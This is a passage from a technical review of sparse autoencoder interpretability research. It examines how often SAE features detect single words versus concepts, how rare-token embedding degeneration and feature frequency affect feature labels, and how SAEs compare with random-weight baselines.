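In SAEs with the table, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any isolated token. These SAEs also matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm scored the complexity of 20 features from each of several SAEs, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Their scale ran from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. Adding the table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 in one SAE design and from 1.1 to 2.9 in another. They call these results preliminary because they scored only 20 features per SAE.

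The fall from 76% to below 5% exaggerates the effect, because the SAEs differ in size and training and the 5% counts only strong responses. For a fairer comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm trained an SAE in the same way but without the table, and far more of its features had an encoder direction close to the activation for a single token. So the table reduces the number of word features, and this is better evidence for the explanation than the correlation with frequency.

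Removing single words still leaves many features that don't represent concepts. In one SAE with the table, Dooms and Wilhelm categorized about 25 features. Most of those they could describe were still active on word fragments, pairs of tokens, or words near certain punctuation. They classed only one, a feature for movie storylines, as broadly thematic. Short phrases also recur often, so training favors features for them too.

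### Features dominated by one word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, set a much stricter test. They analyzed 3.9 million features from SAEs for six models and looked for single-token features, whose activation is dominated by one word and its variants. For each feature they took the top 20 activating tokens from Neuronpedia and computed two measures. The gap ratio compares the highest activation, $v_1$, with the next highest, $v_2$:

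$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that the most frequent token fills, where $t_i$ is the token in place $i$:

$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{20}$$

Upper- and lower-case forms count as the same token, and in practice so do forms with the same stem, such as "follow" and "followed". If a feature's two highest activations are 10 and 6, its gap is 0.4. If 14 of the 20 places contain "follow" or a variant, its purity is 0.7.

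The main analysis requires a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a top token that begins a word. The results for GPT-2 Small depend heavily on these choices:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Must begin a word | Features found | Reported share | Share of all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
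| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The reported shares are the number of single-token features found in all 12 layers divided by the number of features in one layer. In the last column, the divisor is the total number of features in all 12 layers, 294,912. Single-token features then make up about one in 800 features at the chosen thresholds, and only 2.4% even at the loosest.

Most of the fall from 29.2% to 1.48% comes from the rule about words. At the same gap and purity, it removes 91% of the features, leaving 364 of 4,227. Most of the excluded features are dominated by tokens such as word fragments. Excluding them makes sense in a study of words, but a feature that detects a fragment is no closer to representing a concept than one that detects a word.

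The gap threshold does much less to rule out chance. Cho and colleagues compared it with a random baseline that splits activation among 20 tokens, and found that 1% of random gaps exceed 0.77. They describe their threshold of 0.3 as conservative because it is well below that value. In fact this makes it lenient, since random gaps above 0.3 are common. In the simplest baseline of this kind, where every way of splitting the activation is equally likely, the chance of a gap above $g$ is

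$$P(\text{gap} > g) = \prod_{i=2}^{20} \frac{i}{i + g/(1-g)}$$

For $g = 0.3$ the chance is about 35%. In this version 1% of gaps exceed 0.68, rather than 0.77, so the paper's baseline probably produces large gaps even more often.

Other evidence suggests that the 364 features are a real group. The label on Neuronpedia contains the top token for 64% of them, compared with 8% of other features. Their decoder directions are, on average, 4.7 times as similar to each other as those of other features in layer 0. In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues selected single-token features by a different method and removed their contribution. The model's score for the word fell significantly more than when they removed that of comparable features in 178 of the 208 layers they tested. The size of the group is much less certain. With the same thresholds, a fresh export of the top ten tokens for each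 feature gave 164 features instead of 364.

The other selection method can't establish what share of features are single-token features either. Cho and colleagues needed it because the activation test found almost nothing in one family of SAEs, where a conversion step had changed the distribution of activations. This method compares each feature's decoder direction with the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and keeps features whose gap on this comparison is in the top 1% of their layer, so it can never find more than about 1%. Cho and colleagues applied it to eight SAE designs in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and six had between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token features. The similarity may only reflect the 1% limit, though they take it as a sign that the design makes little difference.

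### Which words get a feature?

Single-token features in Cho and colleagues' sample tend to respond to moderately common words. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% respond to a token ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, compared with 26.7% of other features. Only 5.7% respond to one of the 1,000 most common tokens, and 27.8% respond to a token outside the 10,000 most common. Cho and colleagues suggest that rare words have to share features, while the meaning of very common words such as "the" depends too much on context for a dedicated feature to help.

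The evidence is stronger for rare words than for very common ones, because the three groups contain very different numbers of tokens. Layer 0 has 331 single-token features, so the percentages correspond to about 19 features for the top 1,000 tokens, 220 for the next 9,000, and 92 for the remaining 40,000 or so. That is 19 features per 1,000 tokens in the most common group, 24 in the middle group and 2 in the rarest, so a very common token is almost as likely to have its own feature as a moderately common one. Very common tokens look underrepresented in the percentages mainly because many other features also have one as their top token.

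A feature for a single word can receive a label that sounds like a concept. Cho and colleagues found single-token features for "operatorname", a command for typesetting mathematics, in two SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia labels one "the string operatorname" and the other "mathematical operators and functions".

### Responding to a word and responding only to that word

The 76% and the 1.48% come from the same set of SAEs but measure different things. A feature counts towards the 76% if any isolated token activates it, whatever else it responds to. It counts towards the 1.48% only if one word dominates its strongest activations. A feature for "weeks", "months" and "years" counts towards the 76% but probably not towards the 1.48%.

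The two tests also find their features in different layers. Of the 364 single-token features that Cho and colleagues found, 331 are in layer 0, where the model has not yet combined information from different tokens, so a feature has little to respond to except the token itself. They found one in layer 8, where the other test's 76% amounts to about 18,700 features.

The difference in definitions probably doesn't explain all of that gap. Nine of the 21 features that Dooms and Wilhelm read in layer 8 respond to a single token, and at least five of those tokens are ordinary words. Because the sample is small, the true share of single-token features could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 63%. Even if only 5% of the layer's features responded to single words, there would be more than 1,200 of them.

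The gap ratio may be one reason, because as written it compares the two highest activations even if they belong to the same word. Suppose a feature responds only to "tide", and its two strongest activations are 10 and 9.8. Its purity is 1, but its gap is 0.02, so it fails the test. The readings could also err in the other direction, because strong examples can leave out other words the feature responds to, as with the invented "boat" and "catamaran" features. The true number in layer 8 is probably well above one and well below 18,700, but neither test narrows that range much.

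A feature can also respond to only one word without responding to it every time. In EleutherAI's example, a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Its top 20 activations would all be on "stop", but the feature carries information about context that a plain detector for "stop" would lack.

### Token entropy

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measure how widely a feature's activations are spread over the vocabulary. Let $\pi_i(v)$ be the share of feature $i$'s active positions that fall on token $v$. The token entropy is

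$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v) \log \pi_i(v)$$

Token entropy is zero for a feature that is active on a single token. If the activations are evenly spread over "tide", "tides", "tidal" and "ebb", it is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The effective number of tokens is $e^{H_i}$, which is 4 here. Unlike the gap ratio and purity, token entropy uses every activation in the sample, so it also reflects the weaker examples. But it counts weak activations as much as strong ones, and it can't distinguish a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" from one that is active on "stop" anywhere.

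Gerasimov and colleagues used this measure to ask whether word detectors are an accident of training. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and changed only the random starting values. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. (Stable features were much rarer in SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2, even though their labels could still score well.)

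Stable and unstable features can both have low or high token entropy. Stable features range from single words and close synonyms to broader concepts, while unstable ones range from punctuation to word fragments that share a few letters. So a feature that detects a single word can be highly reproducible. High entropy doesn't guarantee that a feature represents a concept, because many unrelated words contain the same letters.

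The automatic labels show the difference more clearly. Among labels that scored above 0.7 on detection, 38.9% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the labels for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. But there were many more stable features, so they had about 740 of the "substring" labels, compared with about 400 for unstable features. Discarding unstable features would therefore leave most of these surface detectors in place. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so some of the difference in labels could come from frequency.

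### Surface patterns and concepts

A feature can respond to many different words and still detect only a surface pattern, such as capital letters. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted concepts directly. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE. A language model read ten strongly activating passages for each feature, all from different documents. A feature passed if one concept or function explained at least six of the passages and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them.

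In a standard SAE trained on individual tokens, 17.2% of features passed. In another token-level design, which encourages neighboring tokens to share features, 16.8% passed. When Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the average activation over 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% passed. Averaging should favor concepts, because a word that occurs once in 128 tokens contributes less than 1% of the average, while a topic can affect most of the tokens.

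The other 82.8% of features in the standard SAE may not all be word detectors, because a feature also failed if its passages had nothing clear in common. Wang and colleagues don't report how many failed for each reason. The judge also saw only strong activations, so some features that passed may respond more weakly to other things.

Wang and colleagues also looked for features that detect reasoning, such as backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. They rewrote passages to remove words that often signal backtracking, such as "wait", while keeping the backtracking itself. The best backtracking feature from the averaged SAE was still active on 66% of the rewritten passages, compared with less than 5% for the token-level SAEs. This comparison puts the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because the rewriting also removed words that had activated their features. Still,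 *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) also found that, depending on the setup, 30% to 78% of candidate reasoning features have more than half their total activation on just 30 tokens.

The share of word detectors may also depend on what the model was trained to do. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models trained for search, which turn queries and documents into vectors and compare them. They had a language model sort all 32,768 features of an SAE into three types. About a third were lexical, such as a feature for "bridge" in the names of different bridges. A tenth covered a narrow meaning, such as the one shared by "buy" and "purchase", and the rest covered broad topics, such as archaeology. A human check of 500 classifications found no disagreements.

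In a large collection of documents, a few of these features are very common and many are rare, roughly following Zipf's law, as word frequencies do. Clavié and colleagues could treat the features as words in BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rarer words. For one search model, this worked slightly better than comparing the vectors directly. But about two thirds of these features are not lexical, so word-like frequencies are not enough to show that a dictionary mostly detects words.

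## What does the rarity of a word do to its features and labels?

Rare words seldom have their own SAE feature, as Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. An SAE gains little from a feature it can rarely use, and the language model also tends to represent rare words less well. During training, the vectors for rare words drift into the same region and become harder to tell apart, which is called rare-word degeneration.

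### How training pushes rare words together

A language model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it turns the text so far into another vector, the hidden state $h$, and compares $h$ with the embedding $w_l$ of every token $l$. The probability of a particular token $r$ is

$$p_r(h) = \frac{e^{h \cdot w_r}}{\sum_l e^{h \cdot w_l}}$$

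Training adjusts the embeddings to make the correct next token more probable. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and $y_t$ is the token that comes next, the gradient of the training loss for the embedding of $r$ is

$$\nabla_{w_r} L = -\sum_{t:\, y_t = r} \left(1 - p_r(h_t)\right) h_t \; + \sum_{t:\, y_t \neq r} p_r(h_t)\, h_t$$

Each training step moves the embedding against the gradient, so the left-hand sum pulls it towards the hidden states where $r$ is the correct answer, and the right-hand sum pushes it away from all the others.

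Suppose a model with 50,000 tokens has just begun training and gives each token a probability of 1/50,000. Over a million tokens of text, a word that occurs once gets one pull with a weight of about 1 and 999,999 pushes with a weight of 1/50,000 each, which add up to about 20. A word that occurs 1,000 times gets about the same total push, but a total pull of about 1,000. The pushes on rare words come from almost the same hidden states, so they are almost identical. They move rare words in the same direction, and little else sets those words apart. The push weakens as the model learns to give rare words lower probabilities, but by then their embeddings have already moved.

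These pushes would cancel out if the hidden states pointed evenly in all directions. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) works out when the pushes don't cancel. In an English-to-German translation model trained for the paper, almost every pair of word embeddings had a positive cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The embeddings formed a narrow cone, whereas those from Word2Vec, an older method, spread out around the origin.

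Their explanation starts with a token that never occurs in the training text. If everything else in the model stays fixed, training only has to make this token less likely. Moving its embedding in any direction that has a negative dot product with every hidden state does this, and the embedding can keep moving that way without limit. Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region that contains them all) does not contain the origin.

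Layer normalization, a standard step in many language models, makes this very likely. It rescales the entries of each vector so that their average is zero, then multiplies each entry $z_i$ by a learned scale $g_i$ and adds a learned offset $b_i$. Since $h_i = g_i z_i + b_i$ and the $z_i$ sum to zero,

$$\sum_i \frac{h_i}{g_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every hidden state. Unless it is zero, all the hidden states lie on a flat surface that doesn't pass through the origin, and they all have a negative component along the direction pointing directly away from that surface. Llama and Gemma models use a simpler normalization with no offset, so this derivation doesn't cover them, although their hidden states may share a direction for other reasons.

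Gao and colleagues show that, under certain smoothness conditions, the best embedding for a rare word is close to the best embedding for a word that never occurs. If the rare word appears in a small share $\varepsilon$ of sentences, the bound on the squared distance between the two embeddings shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Two rare words are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their embeddings end up near each other. This argument treats the rest of the model as already trained, which is a large simplification because all the embeddings and hidden states change together.

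### Freezing the rare words

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) studied how token embeddings change when a whole model is trained together. They trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia articles and divided its vocabulary into the most frequent 30% of tokens, the middle 50% and the rarest 20%. Early in training, the rare tokens' embeddings clustered together before the others. They then retrained the model with the rare embeddings frozen at their random starting values.

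| Measure | Normal training | Rare embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropy of frequent tokens | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Isotropy of all tokens | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity on frequent tokens | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Perplexity on rare tokens | 814 | 3,018 |
| Perplexity on all tokens | 20.77 | 20.78 |

Isotropy is close to 1 when the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. Freezing the rare embeddings made the frequent ones much more evenly spread, so rare words cause a good deal of the crowding among common words too. Predictions of rare words became far worse, as expected, since their embeddings were never trained. But overall perplexity hardly changed, because rare words make up so little of the text. Representing them well therefore does little to reduce the training loss.

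Yu and colleagues also split the push into two parts and switched each off in turn. Removing the part that comes from hidden states where the next token is another rare word changed little. When they removed the other part, which comes from hidden states where the next token is not rare, perplexity on rare tokens fell by a factor of almost ten. In a separate comparison, weakening the push on rare tokens instead of removing it lowered their perplexity from 439 to 75 and left overall perplexity at 15.51. Both models trained on the same text, so the poor predictions were not simply due to a lack of examples.

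Gao and colleagues had suggested another remedy, penalizing similar embeddings during training. Zhang, Gao and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that degeneration can still occur under certain conditions even with this penalty.

### Which models suffer less?

In models such as GPT-2, the embeddings that predict the next token also represent tokens at the input, so anything that crowds them together affects what the first layer receives. Other models, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia, have separate input embeddings. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that a token's input embedding in these models changes only when the token appears in the input, apart from weight decay, a common training rule that gradually shrinks it. A rare token's input embedding stays small or close to its random starting value, but it isn't pushed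 away from hidden states, so features in the early layers of these models should be less affected.

The effect also looks different in models that learn by filling in missing text. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Okumura, 2024) examined two of them, BART and RoBERTa, and found that their embeddings did not collapse into a cone during further training on new tasks. Still, RoBERTa's rare tokens had an isotropy of 0.32, compared with 0.69 for frequent ones, and most of the neighbors of "everlasting" in BART were unrelated to it in meaning. Removing the main shared directions from BART's embeddings spread them more evenly but did not improve its summaries, so an even spread is not enough to give rare words useful representations.

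Vectors in a language model can also point in similar directions for reasons other than rare words. Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found that hidden states do this in language models whose training objective should not directly cause it, and in models for other kinds of data. A shared direction in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence of rare-word degeneration by itself.

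### Rare words in context

A study of BERT seems to point the other way. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) trained simple classifiers to identify a word from the vector for a single occurrence of it, taken from BERT's last four layers. Each classifier chose among 1,000 words and had seen one example of each. The error rate was 3% for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in BERT's training data and 40% for words that occurred more than 10 million times.

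Zhou and colleagues also measured how much a word's vectors vary. For each of 500 words, they took ten occurrences and found the smallest ball containing all ten vectors. The ball's radius rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency, with a correlation of 0.63. So rare words in BERT are easier to identify than common ones, and their vectors vary less between contexts.

Both findings can be true because they concern different vectors. Gao and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, studied embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one per token. Zhou and colleagues studied the cloud of vectors that a word produces after many layers have combined it with its context. Two clouds with close centers are still easy to separate if each cloud is small compared with the gap between them, and rare words have small clouds.

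The studies also cover different words. BERT's vocabulary mostly consists of words that occurred more than about 10,000 times in its training data. A word with 100 to 1,000 occurrences generally has no embedding of its own, so BERT splits it into more common pieces, such as "inter" and "mission" for "intermission". Zhou and colleagues used only the vector for the first piece, yet the error rate was 4% for words split into several pieces, compared with 17% for words kept whole. The later pieces had evidently changed the vector for "inter" enough for it to identify the whole word.

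A classifier can recognize a rare word's vector even if the vector contains little about the word's meaning. Rare words may also occur in more uniform sentences, which would make their clouds smaller even in an ideal model. Part of the frequency effect could also come from polysemy, because common words tend to have more meanings and the classifiers were wrong 34% of the time for words with more than ten senses, compared with 4% for words with only one.

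The size of these clouds distorts comparisons between words. "Alcohol" and "chemistry" have small clouds, and BERT's vectors imply a similarity of 5.8 on a ten-point scale, while people rated it 3.6. "Eliminate" and "out" have large clouds, and the vectors imply a similarity of 0.8, while people rated it 4.4. The clouds for names of African countries have about 85% of the radius of those for North American countries, and BERT's vectors make the African names look more alike.

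### From crowded vectors to wrong labels

These experiments measured embeddings and vectors in context, and none of them tested feature labels. The effects on labels are inferences.

Rarity probably produces some features whose top passages contain unrelated rare strings. If rare tokens share a direction, an SAE feature that lies along it will be active on many of them. Its top 20 passages might include part of a username, a fragment of a chemical name and a Norwegian word. An explainer will either find no pattern or invent one, such as "technical and foreign terms", although the tokens have little in common except rarity. Such features should be most common in the early layers of models with shared input and output embeddings. A researcher could check for them by looking up the frequency of each top token.

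Rarity could also keep a word out of the top passages. If common words have larger clouds, their activations on a given feature will probably vary more, and they could fill the top 20, as "boat" did in the invented feature B. This is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues measured the size of the whole cloud, while a feature depends only on the spread along its own direction.

A more basic problem is that rare features provide few examples. For a feature that is active on one token in a million, finding 20 activations takes about 20 million tokens of text. If only 25 passages activate a feature, the top 20 include most of them, so there is little bias towards strong examples, but the label depends more on which passages happen to be in the text. Suppose a fifth of a feature's activations involve a second meaning. Five activations chosen at random would have a 33% chance of missing that meaning,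 compared with 1% for 20.

The passages may not be independent either. A rare name can occur ten times in one article and nowhere else, so a feature's top passages might come from just two or three documents, and its label might describe those documents' topics. Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking every passage from a different document.

### Tokens the model hardly saw

Some tokens are so rare in the training text that the model learns almost nothing about them. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, often from different text. A string that is common in the vocabulary's source text gets its own token even if it barely occurs in the model's training text. "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, is a well-known example. The method that builds the vocabulary also creates intermediate fragments, such as "TheNitrome" on the way to "TheNitromeFan",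 which hardly ever occur by themselves afterwards.

Land and Bartolo find under-trained tokens without access to the training data. In models that share input and output embeddings, they average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and look for other tokens whose embeddings point in a similar direction. This works because training pushes the embeddings of all unused tokens in a similar direction. In models with separate input embeddings, they look for tokens whose input embeddings are unusually short. They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that would normally make the model repeat a token, and confirm a token as under-trained if its probability never reaches 1%.

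| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 999 | 49 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has four times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 Medium. Pythia has few, probably because its vocabulary was built from the same text the model was trained on. OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their measures with the number of times each token occurred in it. The two were strongly correlated across the whole range of frequencies, which is good evidence that a token's embedding reflects how often the token occurred in training.

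Under-trained tokens rarely appear among top activations because they rarely appear in text. They matter more when researchers feed the whole vocabulary to a model, as Dooms and Wilhelm did with isolated tokens. A feature that responds to an under-trained token may be responding to an almost untrained vector, so its label shouldn't be based on that token. These tokens probably have little effect on Dooms and Wilhelm's overall figures, since only about 0.1% of GPT-2 Medium's tokens are confirmed to be under-trained.

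An under-trained token can also be common in the text used for labeling. Land and Bartolo found that the tab character appears untrained in GPT-2, perhaps because the developers converted or removed tabs before training. If someone labels GPT-2's features with a corpus that includes tab-indented code, the model will process this token many times. The resulting activations could be unusual enough to fill the top places for many features, as a few odd sentences did in BERT. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

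### Features that almost never fire

SAE features can themselves be extremely rare. When Bricken and colleagues built their 2023 dictionary, they found a separate cluster of features that fired very rarely. In their main SAE, 4% of features were never active and another 7% belonged to this cluster. Anthropic reported in a February 2024 note that most features in very wide SAEs ended up in the cluster and had no obvious interpretation.

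*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an independent attempt to reproduce the work, found a far larger cluster. Its SAE had 16,384 features and used activations from a one-layer model. About 60% of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average. One input activated 95% of them at once, or more than 9,000 features.

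The top passages for the features in this cluster had no clear theme, and small edits that did not seem to affect the meaning lowered the activations. Removing the whole cluster reduced the SAE's main performance measure only from 92% to 91%. A label for one of these features would therefore be close to meaningless, and since so many of them share a direction, thousands could have much the same top passages. An automatic explainer might still produce a plausible label for each.

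A commenter on the post suggests that these features are dying. A feature that doesn't help reconstruction only adds to the sparsity penalty, so training moves its encoder direction $w$ to make the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$ as small as possible. This objective is the same for all useless features, so their encoder directions converge. Similarly, training moves the embeddings of rare words away from the hidden states to keep the words' probabilities low. A feature's weights change only when it is active, so they change very slowly as it nears complete inactivity.

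If this is right, the firing rate of such a feature reflects how long training ran rather than how rare a concept is. But in the post, the cluster's firing rates rose late in training, which counts against this explanation because dying features should fire less and less often. The same shared direction also appeared in a second SAE with a different random start, which suggests that it depends on something in the language model. A later SAE, trained on a two-layer model, had few very rare features and some that were never active, so the cluster seems to vary with the setup.

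Researchers often discard very rare features, and they may lose real features along with failed ones. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) aimed for about 10% of features to have no activations in 100,000 tokens, and they acknowledge that this group mixes very rare features with failed ones. If activations are independent, a working feature that activates on one token in 100,000 has a 37% chance of not activating in a sample of that size, and one that activates on one token in a million has a 90% chance.

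### Do rare features keep their labels when training is repeated?

Rare features also vary more between training runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M with different random starts. They paired up the features of two SAEs to make the overall match as close as possible and compared the decoder directions in each pair:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine similarity |
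|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues also had a language model label both features in each pair and rate how similar the labels' meanings were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. The average pair of the rarest features falls in the lower range, which suggests that retraining the SAE would often produce a feature with a different label. This is an inference, because they did not report the label ratings by frequency. Similarity also varies widely among the rarest features, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and some of them match well.

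The instability may arise partly because SAEs devote few features to rare concepts. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with only 80 features in total on artificial data that had ten groups of 80 true features each. The most common group occurred ten times as often as the rarest. The number of features an SAE devoted to a group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency to the power 1.4. By that rule, the most common group gets about 38 features and the rarest gets one or two.

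### How many true features does an SAE recover?

Researchers know every true feature in artificial data, so they can also check which ones an SAE finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 true features, each with a random direction. About 20 features were active at a time. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, and checked how closely any learned direction matched each true one.

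In the more realistic version, the frequencies of the true features ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but each recovered fewer than half of the true features. TopK, which keeps exactly the 20 strongest features for each input, recovered the most, at 43%. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

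An SAE can miss many true features without a large loss because some features activate far more often than others. Korznikov and colleagues spread the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of true features produce about 55% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% produce almost 99%. An SAE that recovered exactly that 43% would miss more than half the true features, but its reconstruction error would be only slightly higher than if it had recovered them all.

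But rarity isn't the main reason the other three designs did so badly. In a second version, where every true feature was equally common, these designs explained 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK closely matched only three of the 3,200. Unequal frequencies helped the three designs by making some features common enough to find. The effect of rarity is clearest for TopK, which recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common and 43% when they were not.

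It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to language models. The experiment's true features were active independently of one another, unlike those in real text, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. But the experiment's artificial data is very crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions. In a typical setup, their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, had one for every 14. Less crowding should make features easier to separate.

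If real SAEs behave this way, a rare concept may have no feature of its own even though the model represents it. Its activations would be spread over features for more common things, where they would rarely reach the top 20. A search through the labels would find nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the concept.

### Comparing SAEs with random baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some of the weights at random values. One version has a random decoder and another has a random encoder. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B:

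| SAE | Variance explained | Finding concepts | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Finding concepts" measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as a text's topic, and chance is 0.5. "Editing facts" measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others. Korznikov and colleagues also labeled 200 features from each SAE and scored the labels by detection. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

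That conclusion is reasonable, but the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong match. The encoder, which determines which passages activate a feature, can also learn freely. Good labels are therefore not very surprising. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The closest one for finding concepts is far behind at editing facts.

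The random encoder is the most informative baseline for labels, because each of its features activates according to a random direction and a learned threshold. About 30% of its features still had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. This resembles the result in BERT, where the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons. The test excluded features active on fewer than one token in a million, so these accuracies don't cover the rarest features.

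## Are features that fire often harder to label?

How often a feature fires seems to have little effect on how hard it is to label, except at the extremes. The rarest features activate on too few passages for a researcher to work from. Many features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens are also hard to label from their top activations, because 20 passages are a tiny and unusual sample of what activates them.

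### Twenty passages out of 320,000 activations

In a corpus of 3.2 million tokens, a feature that is active on a tenth of the tokens has 320,000 activations, and the peaks of its top 20 fragments make up about 0.006% of them. The invented tide feature had 640 activations in the same corpus, so the peaks of its top 20 fragments made up about 3%.

The top 20 activations therefore lie much further out in the tail for the frequent feature. Suppose that 1% of each feature's activations come from a minority pattern, that these average two standard deviations higher than the rest, and that both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The minority pattern then makes up about 17% of the top 20 for a feature with 640 activations, and about 95% for a feature with 320,000. Although both features respond to the same mix, the frequent one would get a label that describes 1% of its activations.

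In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained several SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and read the features that fired most often. One recurring feature responds to the first token of a passage and is active on about 30% of tokens. Its activation at the first token is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. Most of its activations are much smaller and fall on later tokens that seem unrelated to each other. The passages were 64 tokens long, so first tokens can account for only about 5% of the feature's activations, but they account for all the largest ones.

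The label "the first token of a passage" would fit every top example but miss about 95% of the activations. An explainer might not even find that label, since the top passages would open with a jumble of words. Gao and colleagues suspect that the smaller activations are interference, meaning that later tokens happen to point slightly in the same direction. Templeton and colleagues also offered interference as one possible explanation for the weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

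Another recurring feature is active on about 20% of tokens. Its top activations are mostly in repetitive text, such as lists of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves, but a random sample of its activations again looks unrelated.

### What do dense features respond to?

Features that are active on more than 10% of tokens are often called dense. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features are a by-product of SAE training, in which case there would be nothing to label. Working on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the directions of one SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, dense features appeared again. Something in the model's activations therefore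 produces them, although this test alone can't show that the model uses it.

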